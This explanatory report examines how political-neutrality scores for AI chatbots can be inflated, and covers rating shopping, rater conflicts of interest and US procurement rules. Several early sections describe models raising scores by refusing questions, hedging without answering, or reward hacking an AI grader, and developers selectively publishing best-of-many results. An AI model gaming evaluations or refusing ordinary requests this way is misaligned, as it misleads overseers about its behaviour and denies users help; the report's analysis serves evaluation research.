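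A chatbot can improve its score by refusing difficult questions if the rater leaves refusals out of the average, as Bruinsma and colleagues did in their Swedish study. Suppose a model answers 80 questions without slant and 20 with the strongest possible slant to the left, which counts as +2. Its average is +0.4. If it refuses those 20 questions, its average falls to zero. Refusals can also help in tests of opposing requests. Amayuelas and colleagues, who adapted Anthropic's method, counted a pair as even-handed if the model declined both requests. Anthropic publishes each model's refusal rate separately, so readers of its results would notice a model that often refused.

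There is little evidence so far that models raise their neutrality scores by refusing. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused most often (9% of the time) and was the least even-handed, while Grok 4 almost never refused and was the second most even-handed. Amayuelas and colleagues found only 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages, and leaving them out made little difference to the results.

### Cheap ways to raise a neutrality score

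There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately gamed a neutrality test, but there is good evidence that raising a score takes little training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 political prompts. Its score on Anthropic's public test rose from 82% to 98%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (91%) and GPT-5.5 (90%).

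They were trying to improve the model rather than to game anything, and their prompts were quite different from Anthropic's. They rewarded the model for helpfulness, meaning whether each answer properly did what the user asked, and for consistency of rhetoric, meaning whether it wrote about politically opposed subjects in the same way. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent when they asked it to criticise Christianity and Islam. It attacked Christianity at length, but declined to attack Islam and criticised particular laws, governments and movements instead.

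Phan and colleagues report that a model rewarded only for consistent rhetoric learns to hedge, refuse and present both sides without answering the question. When rewarded only for helpfulness, it learns to adopt whatever position the user's request implies. This is the most direct evidence that a neutrality score can rise without a matching gain in neutrality, though it comes from an experiment on one small model.

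Even the model trained on both qualities scored only 61.5% for consistent rhetoric, up from 20.9%, though it scored 98% on Anthropic's test. Both improvements may well be real, especially since the AI model that did the grading was not the one used in training. But someone who saw only the 98% would think there was almost nothing left to fix.

System instructions can produce a similar trade-off. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, the models' rhetoric became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about as much. A rater who measured only rhetoric would have reported a clear improvement.

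**Training on the published test.** A developer could train its model on the questions Anthropic published, so that the model memorised good answers to them. The developer could also write new questions of the same kind, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* indicates how easy that would be.

 

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small Llama model on 3,240 new pairs of prompts, more than twice as many as the test contains. They generated the pairs from the test's 60 broad categories and nine types of task. They wanted to make the model more even-handed, but a developer that wanted only a higher score could use the same method. Its model might become even-handed in general, or only on tasks like those in the test, and the score would not show which. Stray and colleagues report that companies have been tuning their models against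 neutrality tests, but there is no evidence that any company has trained a commercial model on the published questions.

Adding stock caveats could raise a model's score on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives without making its answers balanced. Phan and colleagues point out that a caveat can favour either side depending on where it goes. "Voter ID laws prevent fraud, although they stop some people from voting" leaves a different impression from "Voter ID laws stop some people from voting, although they prevent fraud". A model that always put the same side last would be slanted, even though every answer contained a caveat. The hedging that Phan and colleagues describe makes this tactic plausible, but nobody has shown that a developer added caveats to raise a published score.

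**Giving vague answers.** In Anthropic's check on its graders, described earlier, GPT-5 passed some neutral-sounding answers that did not do the task, while Claude failed them. So researchers have observed a grader rewarding empty answers, though not a developer taking advantage of it. (The two graders' pass marks were also not exactly comparable, because Anthropic could read Claude's probabilities but not GPT-5's.)

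The choice of grader can affect a score more than the differences between models do. Amayuelas and colleagues had three AI graders judge the same pairs, and the share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That 11-point gap is larger than the 8 points that separated first place from fifth in Anthropic's original test. A model trained against an AI grader can also learn to produce answers that the grader scores highly instead of doing the task well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To reduce this risk, Phan and colleagues withheld the reward for balance whenever an answer was useless.

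Anthropic's grader checks whether two opposing answers offer similarly strong evidence, but none of the test's three measures checks whether the evidence is true. If the facts strongly favour one side, a model can raise its score by exaggerating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. Anthropic doesn't want this. It asks Claude to be accurate, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the score doesn't take into account whether there is a consensus.

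This problem could easily arise with climate change. Amayuelas and colleagues found models least even-handed on climate change, gender and immigration, where between 60% and 75% of pairs passed, compared with 85.5% overall. The climate prompts asked for arguments for and against environmental policies. The merits of these policies are partly a question of values, so some of the imbalance may be a real fault. But some of it may reflect the evidence, and a developer could raise its model's score by removing both kinds of imbalance.

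Phan and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean further left. If that holds for today's models, a developer could reduce the measured lean by putting less weight on truthfulness in training, though no one has observed this.

### When developers train for what they test

Developers openly train their models toward the qualities their own tests reward. OpenAI built its test to "test and train" its models. It wrote the reference answers to fit its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and used those answers to develop the grading rules. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading and was also among the models that performed best.

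Anthropic has trained its models since early 2024 to match written descriptions of good character. One is that Claude should answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others are that it should explain different perspectives and keep its own opinions out of controversies such as abortion and gun control. Anthropic's test gives higher scores for helping both sides equally and, in a secondary measure, for acknowledging opposing views.

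On a favourable reading, this is how development should work. A company decides what good behaviour is, trains for it and checks whether the training succeeded. Anthropic was also using these traits well before it published the automated test in November 2025, so it is very unlikely to have written them to pass that version. The traits also don't match the test perfectly. One trait is to avoid writing rhetoric that could serve as propaganda, while the test includes requests for persuasive political essays and counts it as a refusal if the model declines.

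The less favourable reading is that the exercise is circular. If Anthropic's idea of neutrality has a blind spot, the training, the test and the Claude model that does the grading may all share it. A score of 95% would then show that Claude behaves as Anthropic intended, but not that other people would consider it neutral. The checks on the graders hint at a shared blind spot, since the even-handedness scores from two Claude graders correlated at more than 0.99, compared with 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. But the Claude grader also scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than Anthropic's own models, so any favouritism can't have been very strong.

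Tests that Anthropic did not design are better evidence. Four of the five outside tests compared earlier, all but the Swedish study, put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, as Anthropic's own test did. These results support the favourable reading on which company ranks higher, but they don't support the figure of 95%, since Claude gave both sides in only 57% of its answers to the Post and met 57% of Vetto's criteria.

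OpenAI's reported 30% improvement is harder to judge. Its models ranked last among the four companies' models on three of the same five outside tests, but a model can improve on its predecessor and still trail its rivals. Outsiders would need to run OpenAI's test on the old and new models to confirm the improvement, but OpenAI has not published the full set of questions.

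## Can rated companies choose or influence their raters?

A company can improve its published rating without changing its product at all. If several raters have scored it, it can advertise the best score and keep quiet about the rest. If it is also a customer of the rater, or the two share an owner, the rater may be generous without being asked. Economists have studied the first practice, rating shopping, mainly in credit ratings. The best evidence on the second comes from ESG ratings. (Governments can also put pressure on raters, which the next section covers.)

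### What publishing the best score is worth

Suppose five honest raters score a model whose true quality is 80. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. None of the raters is biased, but if the developer publishes only the highest of the five scores, readers will on average see

$$80+1.163\times4\approx84.7$$

The figure 1.163 is the average value of the largest of five random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average inflation for other numbers of raters is as follows.

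| Ratings obtained | Inflation if errors have a standard deviation of 2 | Inflation if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Doubling the raters' errors doubles the inflation, so companies gain most from shopping for a rater when raters disagree most. Inflation of 4.7 points would matter in practice, since only 3 points separated the top four models in Anthropic's original test.

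The figures in the table are for raters whose errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they use similar grader models, the inflation from choosing the highest of five ratings falls from 4.7 points to 3.3. If all raters made the same errors, a company would gain nothing by shopping among them, but readers would be no better informed.

Real neutrality ratings measure different things, so a developer hardly needs luck to rank well in one of them. Google, xAI and OpenAI each came first in at least one of the seven rankings compared earlier, so all three could truthfully advertise a first place, and Anthropic could advertise a second place.

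### Why investors fall for it

Readers could protect themselves by assuming that any advertised score is the best of several. Economists disagree about what stops them.

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that raters are honest but that investors don't realise companies choose which ratings to publish. Raters largely agree about a simple bond, so the company selling it gains little from seeking a second rating. They differ more about a complicated product, such as a security backed by thousands of mortgages. The model therefore predicts that as products become more complex, companies will shop around more for ratings and published ratings will be more inflated, even if no rater lowers its standards.

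In the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), raters can also lie. A company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater examines it, with some risk of error, and shows the company its report. The company pays only if it wants the report published, so a bad report earns the rater nothing. Some investors understand this arrangement, while others take ratings at face value.

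A rater that privately thinks an investment is bad can still call it good and collect the fee. If the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the rater from then on. Lying therefore pays when

$$F>a\,d\,V$$

where $F$ is the fee, $a$ is the probability that the rater's private assessment is right, $d$ is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and $V$ is the value of the rater's future business. With invented values of 0.9 for $a$, 0.5 for $d$ and 100 for $V$, the rater will lie for any fee above 45. Trusting investors make lying more attractive because they pay more for a well-rated investment, which lets the rater charge a higher fee. So do economic booms, when defaults are rarer.

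A second rater could give investors more information, but it also gives the company another chance at a good report. If honest raters mistake a bad investment for a good one 10% of the time, a company with a bad investment has a 19% chance of getting at least one good report from two raters and a 41% chance from five. In a model by Bolton and colleagues, two raters often produce a worse outcome for the economy than one. When they extend the model so that the value of a rater's reputation depends on its future profits, one rater is always better.

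Neutrality ratings have no equivalent of a bond default, which can expose a lenient credit rating. If developers paid for their ratings and nothing else could later expose a lenient rater, $d$ in the formula would be close to zero and even a small fee would make lying worthwhile. Raters can fix much of this problem by publishing their questions and the models' answers, so that anyone can check a suspicious score. The LessWrong author used the Washington Post's code and instructions to check its test by rerunning it.

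*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) shows that rating shopping can survive even if raters are honest and investors are fully rational, as long as investors don't know which raters the company has approached. If investors know that a company obtained two ratings but see only one, they assume the worst about the other, so the company might as well publish both. If they don't know how many it obtained, they can't tell whether it is withholding a bad rating or never got a second one.

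Rational investors allow for ratings shopping, but they can't tell which companies did it. Suppose half of all developers obtain one neutrality rating and half publish the best of five. Readers who know this will deduct about 2.3 points from every score. The deduction is right on average, but it undervalues the honest developers and overvalues the shoppers by about that amount.

Newspapers and academics publish their ratings whether or not the developer likes the result, so readers can check which ones a launch announcement leaves out. A developer can more easily hide ratings it commissions privately and its own tests of versions it never releases.

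Rating shopping was common in the market for complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, as saying "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a press report that Moody's share of ratings for commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

### What a third competitor did to credit ratings

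Ordinary corporate bonds offer a test of whether competition alone damages ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew much faster with those where it grew more slowly.

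Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk, and became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

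Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition led to worse ratings by reducing the future profits that a good reputation would bring, which weakened the incentive to protect it. They don't blame rating shopping, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the company paid, so a company couldn't suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. They did see signs that companies went to Fitch when the other two had rated them harshly, but that would mean Fitch's customers had lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, not higher.

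Fitch might also have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. To reduce this risk, Becker and Milbourn predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share and got similar results. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

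Studies of other markets have mixed findings on whether competition improves ratings. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study in which the arrival of a second rater improved the ratings of insurance companies. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that more neutrality raters will mean either better ratings or worse ones.

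### When a rater has other business with the company

Berg and colleagues thought rating shopping was an unlikely cause of disagreement among ESG raters, because investors mostly pay for ESG ratings. However, they used ratings from 2014, and about five years later Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris and S&P bought the ESG ratings business of RobecoSAM. Investors could still pay for the ESG ratings, but many of the rated companies were paying the raters' new owners for credit ratings.

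*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) studies ratings after Moody's and S&P acquired ESG raters. It compares companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings with companies that did not, using the consensus of three other ESG raters (Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics) as a benchmark. After the takeovers, the acquired raters gave the paying clients higher ESG ratings. If the clients had really improved, the other three raters should have noticed as well.

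Li, Lou and Zhang found that the higher ratings helped clients issue more green bonds, which finance environmental projects, and helped the parent agencies keep their credit rating business. The higher ratings were also less informative about later ESG news. None of this required a company to choose its rater or ask for a favour. Having investors pay for ratings therefore doesn't make a rater independent if its parent earns money from the rated companies in another way.

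Shared ownership can have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that "sister firms", companies that share a major shareholder with an ESG rater, tended to get higher ratings from that rater. When a change in the rater's ownership turned a company into a sister firm, that rater raised the company's rating but other raters didn't. Sister firms with high ratings often later performed worse on ESG.

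Part of the effect may be innocent, as Tang and colleagues attribute some of it to common owners passing on favourable but unimportant information about the company. The effect was stronger when the shared owner had more influence over the rater, so a small shareholding is less worrying than a controlling one.

### An easy label beside a strict one

Companies that dislike a strict rater can also set up a milder one. In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), Fischer and Lyon model a market in which shoppers prefer green products but can't check a product's environmental quality themselves. A campaign group and the industry can each set a standard and label the products that meet it. The campaign group wants to reduce environmental damage, while the industry wants to raise its profits. Even though both labels are accurate, the environment can be worse off with both than with the campaign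 group's alone.

An invented example shows how. Thirty manufacturers carry the campaign group's label, which requires each of them to cut pollution by 40 tonnes, or 1,200 tonnes in total. The industry then launches a label that requires a cut of only 15 tonnes. Half of the 30 switch to it, and 20 manufacturers that had no label adopt it too. The total cut is now

$$(15\times40)+(35\times15)=1{,}125$$

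which is 75 tonnes less than before. If 30 unlabelled manufacturers had joined instead of 20, the total would have risen to 1,275. The second label therefore helps only if it attracts enough companies that would otherwise have done nothing. The sponsors in the model can also adjust their standards in response to each other, which the example leaves out.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote tests for their own models, so, as with industry labels, the companies chose the standard. A company may well set itself a demanding standard, but a developer that can advertise 95% on its own test has less reason to work on an outsider's test on which it scores 57%. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the company's own test, and mentioned no outside scores.

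### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective publication in AI concerns models' general quality rather than their neutrality. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their direct comparisons, not counting ties.

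In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons. They found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. In the run-up to Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. No academic laboratory had any, so the researchers suspected that only some developers knew about private testing.

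"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, tested how much a developer could gain by entering more than one version of a model. The researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

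LMArena defends its website in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would add about 22.

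More votes would shrink that advantage. LMArena calculates that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the published model. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains from their simulation, but their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the gain from luck alone.

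The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes two possible results when a developer tests many versions and picks one. The chosen version may have scored well by luck, or visitors may prefer it. The operators see no harm in the second, since helping to find the best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

This defence works only if the version that wins votes is also better elsewhere. In the formula $S=Q+T+N$ from the previous section, fresh votes remove the luck ($N$), but they can't separate true quality ($Q$) from skill at the test ($T$). Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data to see how much test-specific skill it could gain. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies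 that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result is still a reason to doubt that the highest-scoring version is the best one for users.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer can enter as many versions as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for the AI company Cohere. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers say Cohere had entered no private versions before their experiments.

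In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. It also promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes. It did not adopt the researchers' main proposal, to publish every version's score permanently, and kept its policy of publishing results only for models the public can use. A developer that tests 10 versions would therefore get no provisional mark, and readers still wouldn't learn how many versions scored lower.

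A developer could also try several versions of a model on a neutrality test and publish only the best score. It would gain more from luck on a smaller test. If a model gives both sides half the time and a test asks 30 randomly chosen questions, as many as the Post asked, the model's score would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Publishing the best of five attempts, each with new questions, would add about 11 points on average. On a test with Anthropic's 1,350 prompt pairs, a model that passes 95% would gain less than 1 point if every pair were independent, or about 2 if the nine pairs on each topic always passed or failed together. No public evidence shows that any developer has chosen among versions this way to improve a neutrality score.

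### Neutrality raters' ties to developers

Forum AI, which publishes NewsBench, also sells services to the industry it rates. It says in its founding statement that it evaluates ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that its experts write original content to fill the gaps they find. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reports that the company charges a monthly fee for evaluations and supplies data that AI companies can use for training. *Forum AI*, a profile by the financial data company Preqin, says that it also offers reward models, which score a model's answers during training so that the model learns to give higher-scoring ones.

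These services could bias NewsBench in opposite directions. Forum AI might rate a paying client too leniently, as the ESG raters owned by Moody's and S&P did. It might also rate everyone too harshly, because bad results create demand for its help. Even without favouritism, a developer that trained on Forum AI's data would learn what Forum AI's experts like, and would probably do better on NewsBench than an equally neutral rival that hadn't.

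Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, has also invested in Forum AI, contributing through its venture fund to a $3 million funding round in October 2025. Perplexity competes with all four chatbots in NewsBench, which did not test Perplexity itself. But Lerer Hippeau led the round, and the ESG evidence suggests that an investor's influence over the rater matters more than whether it owns shares.

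Forum AI argues that it is independent because its experts are politically diverse and global. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* lists among them Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former Speaker of the House. This mix is a sensible protection against political bias, but it protects much less against commercial bias, especially since Axios reports that Forum AI pays some of the experts and that others own shares in it.

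The published results are more reassuring. NewsBench found faults in all four chatbots and, like most of the other tests, found that OpenAI's failures were the most lopsided. Nothing suggests that Forum AI has altered a score to please a client or an investor. If it published a list of its clients, outsiders could use Li, Lou and Zhang's method to check whether clients do better on NewsBench than other raters' results would predict.

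The Washington Post disclosed a partnership with OpenAI, whose model came last in the Post's test, so the partnership evidently didn't get the company a good result. One unfavourable result can't show that such partnerships never affect ratings, but readers who know about the partnership can at least look for signs of its influence.

A developer can also invite its own reviewers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with three outside groups on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. The groups are the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech, which is based at Vanderbilt University. In the announcement, Anthropic gave no publication date for the review and didn't say whether it was paying the groups or whether they could publish criticism without its approval.

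Naming the reviewers before the results are known prevents Anthropic from quietly replacing groups until one happens to report findings it likes. It could still have chosen groups it expected to be sympathetic. Three groups are harder to predict than one, but the public will learn what all three think only if each is free to publish.

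## What happens when governments use neutrality ratings or act against raters?

A government can affect neutrality ratings by refusing to buy models that fail its own test or by investigating the people who publish scores. The US government has put neutrality requirements into its AI contracts since 2025. During that time, one of its regulators has been in a legal fight with a company that rates news outlets.

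### The executive order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking.* A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
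- *Ideological neutrality.* A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The administration's case rests on three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, in pictures users requested. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate the models private customers use, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI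 from federal dollars* (2025) reports Trump's blunter remark that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

The second incident is a clear failure of even-handedness, of a kind that Anthropic's paired requests would detect. Most of the outside tests compared earlier also found more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, so the administration did not invent the problem. The order's definition is harder to defend as neutral, because the order counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI and gives no example of a right-wing dogma. A model that promoted right-wing dogma would still break the general rule, but an official checking for violations would look for left-wing ones first.

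The rule about developers also depends on intention, which a test of a model's answers can't measure. Training can give a model a lean that nobody planned, so the model could fail a test even if its developer hadn't broken that part of the rule.

Developers can also comply with the order by disclosing the ideological judgements in a model through its system instructions, specifications or test results. Fisher and colleagues similarly suggest that developers publish their systems' leanings. In principle, an openly slanted model could meet this part of the standard.

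### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). OMB told agencies to ask anyone selling them a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

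An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, for example because the public will use the model. This can include system instructions, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo gives one example of a method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which Anthropic's test also uses.

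The memo requires no particular test and sets no pass mark. Merve Hickok, an AI policy researcher, objects to letting vendors evaluate themselves. The objection is strong, because a vendor could report a high score on its own test, such as Anthropic's 95%, and leave out much lower scores from outside tests. Agencies can ask for the method as well as the score, but many contracting officers would struggle to judge whether it is sound. But self-evaluation also keeps officials from deciding what counts as a neutral answer. The order had told OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors take different approaches.

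Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must make the disclosure requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there where feasible. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

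### The government's own secret tests

On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, published a draft contract clause that would let the government test models itself. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that the clause would also let the government suspend a model that broke the principles and pursue the contractor for the cost of taking it out of use.

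GSA revised the draft on 17 June and kept the government's right to test. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that officials could run automated tests at any time, without warning and with their own benchmarks. Officials would have to disclose their benchmarks and methods only if they cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

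Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but it also prevents contractors from finding out what standard they must meet. The June draft made this worse by requiring them to ensure that a model followed the principles, whereas in March they only had to make "commercial efforts to ensure" it. If Fisher and colleagues are right that no model can be completely neutral, a contractor could hardly give that guarantee honestly.

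Many contractors also resell models that they neither built nor run. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such companies can't guarantee a model's neutrality. Pullin and colleagues point out that the developer may have no contract with the government and may not know that its model is part of a federal project. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the June draft.

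GSA then softened much of the wording. The table shows how the requirements changed over 15 months.

| Document | Wording on ideology | Contractor's duty | Who tests the model | Decommissioning costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | "Dogmas such as DEI" | Comply with the principles | Not specified | Vendor pays |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | "Dogmas", with no example | Disclose documents | Mainly the vendor | Not specified |
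| GSA draft, March 2026 | Dogmas such as DEI | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Government | Contractor pays |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Dogma", with no example | Ensure compliance | Government | Capped at a percentage set for each contract |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Unsolicited ideological content" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Government | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

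### The clause now in force

As of December 2026, the clause is in force as GSA policy but is not yet a formal regulation. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", an approved departure from GSA's existing rules. It will stay in effect until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. As of October, GSA had not set a date for the rulemaking. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying, but not when a contractor only uses one internally, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

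The government may still test models for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The wording Will quotes doesn't commit the government to revealing its tests, even after a model fails, but contractors must hand over their own testing methods on request. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases a model's bias, so they need their own way of measuring bias.

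The financial penalty is now limited. A contractor that lost a $10 million order for breaking the clause would owe at most $2.5 million in decommissioning costs, though the lost business might well cost it more. The October clause gives the government more power than the June draft in one respect, because officials can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

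Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but notes that GSA can't abandon it while the executive order stands. GSA says it took the comments into account to clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause commercially workable.

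Civil liberties groups remain worried about political misuse. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology had jointly named the principles as a main concern. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the new wording leaves less room for abuse, but that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias, but objects that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become a pretext for rejecting a vendor.

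McSherry's objection holds even for simple cases. If someone asks for a history of voting rights and the model adds its own opinion of voter ID laws, that opinion is clearly unsolicited. If someone asks whether the United States should abolish the electoral college and the model says yes, the user solicited the opinion. The Washington Post marked OpenAI's model down for that answer, but GSA could reasonably pass it. A contractor can't know whether the government will penalize solicited opinions in its test.

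### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

News ratings show what can happen to a rater whose judgements anger powerful people. NewsGuard sells its credibility scores to advertisers, who use them to decide where to place ads. It has also offered its ratings to AI companies since 2023, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), a critical article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Pressure on NewsGuard could therefore affect which sources chatbots rely on.

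In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, a legal order much like a subpoena. The FTC sought records of the company's ratings, methods, customers and finances going back to 2018. That September, the FTC made it a condition of a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic that the merged company not use ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or adherence to journalistic standards.

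In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for protected speech. It points out that Andrew Ferguson accused it of leading boycotts of conservative media before he became the FTC's chairman, and that the merger condition followed lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating. NewsGuard denies any bias against conservatives. It gives Fox News a higher score than MSNBC, for instance, and two advocacy groups once accused it of opposite biases in reports published within months of each other.

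The FTC says it is investigating collusion, not opinions. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson explains that competing advertisers may break antitrust law if they agree to use a shared list to withhold advertising from particular publishers. The demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding, and some of the others went to organisations that don't rate news. Ferguson adds that FTC staff had narrowed the demand to NewsGuard and that NewsGuard had not shown that it had changed what it published.

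The antitrust theory deserves serious consideration because it doesn't depend on whether the ratings are right. Rivals who agree to boycott a publisher could break the law even if they relied on a fair rating. But the merger condition is harder to explain as a measure against collusion alone, since it restricts ratings according to what they measure. NewsGuard can still publish its scores, but it can't sell them to one of the largest buyers of advertising.

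The investigation was also expensive. NewsGuard had handed over 41,183 pages of documents by early 2026, and its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Such costs may be a normal part of any investigation, as Ferguson believes, but a university research group that rates chatbots would probably find them hard to bear.

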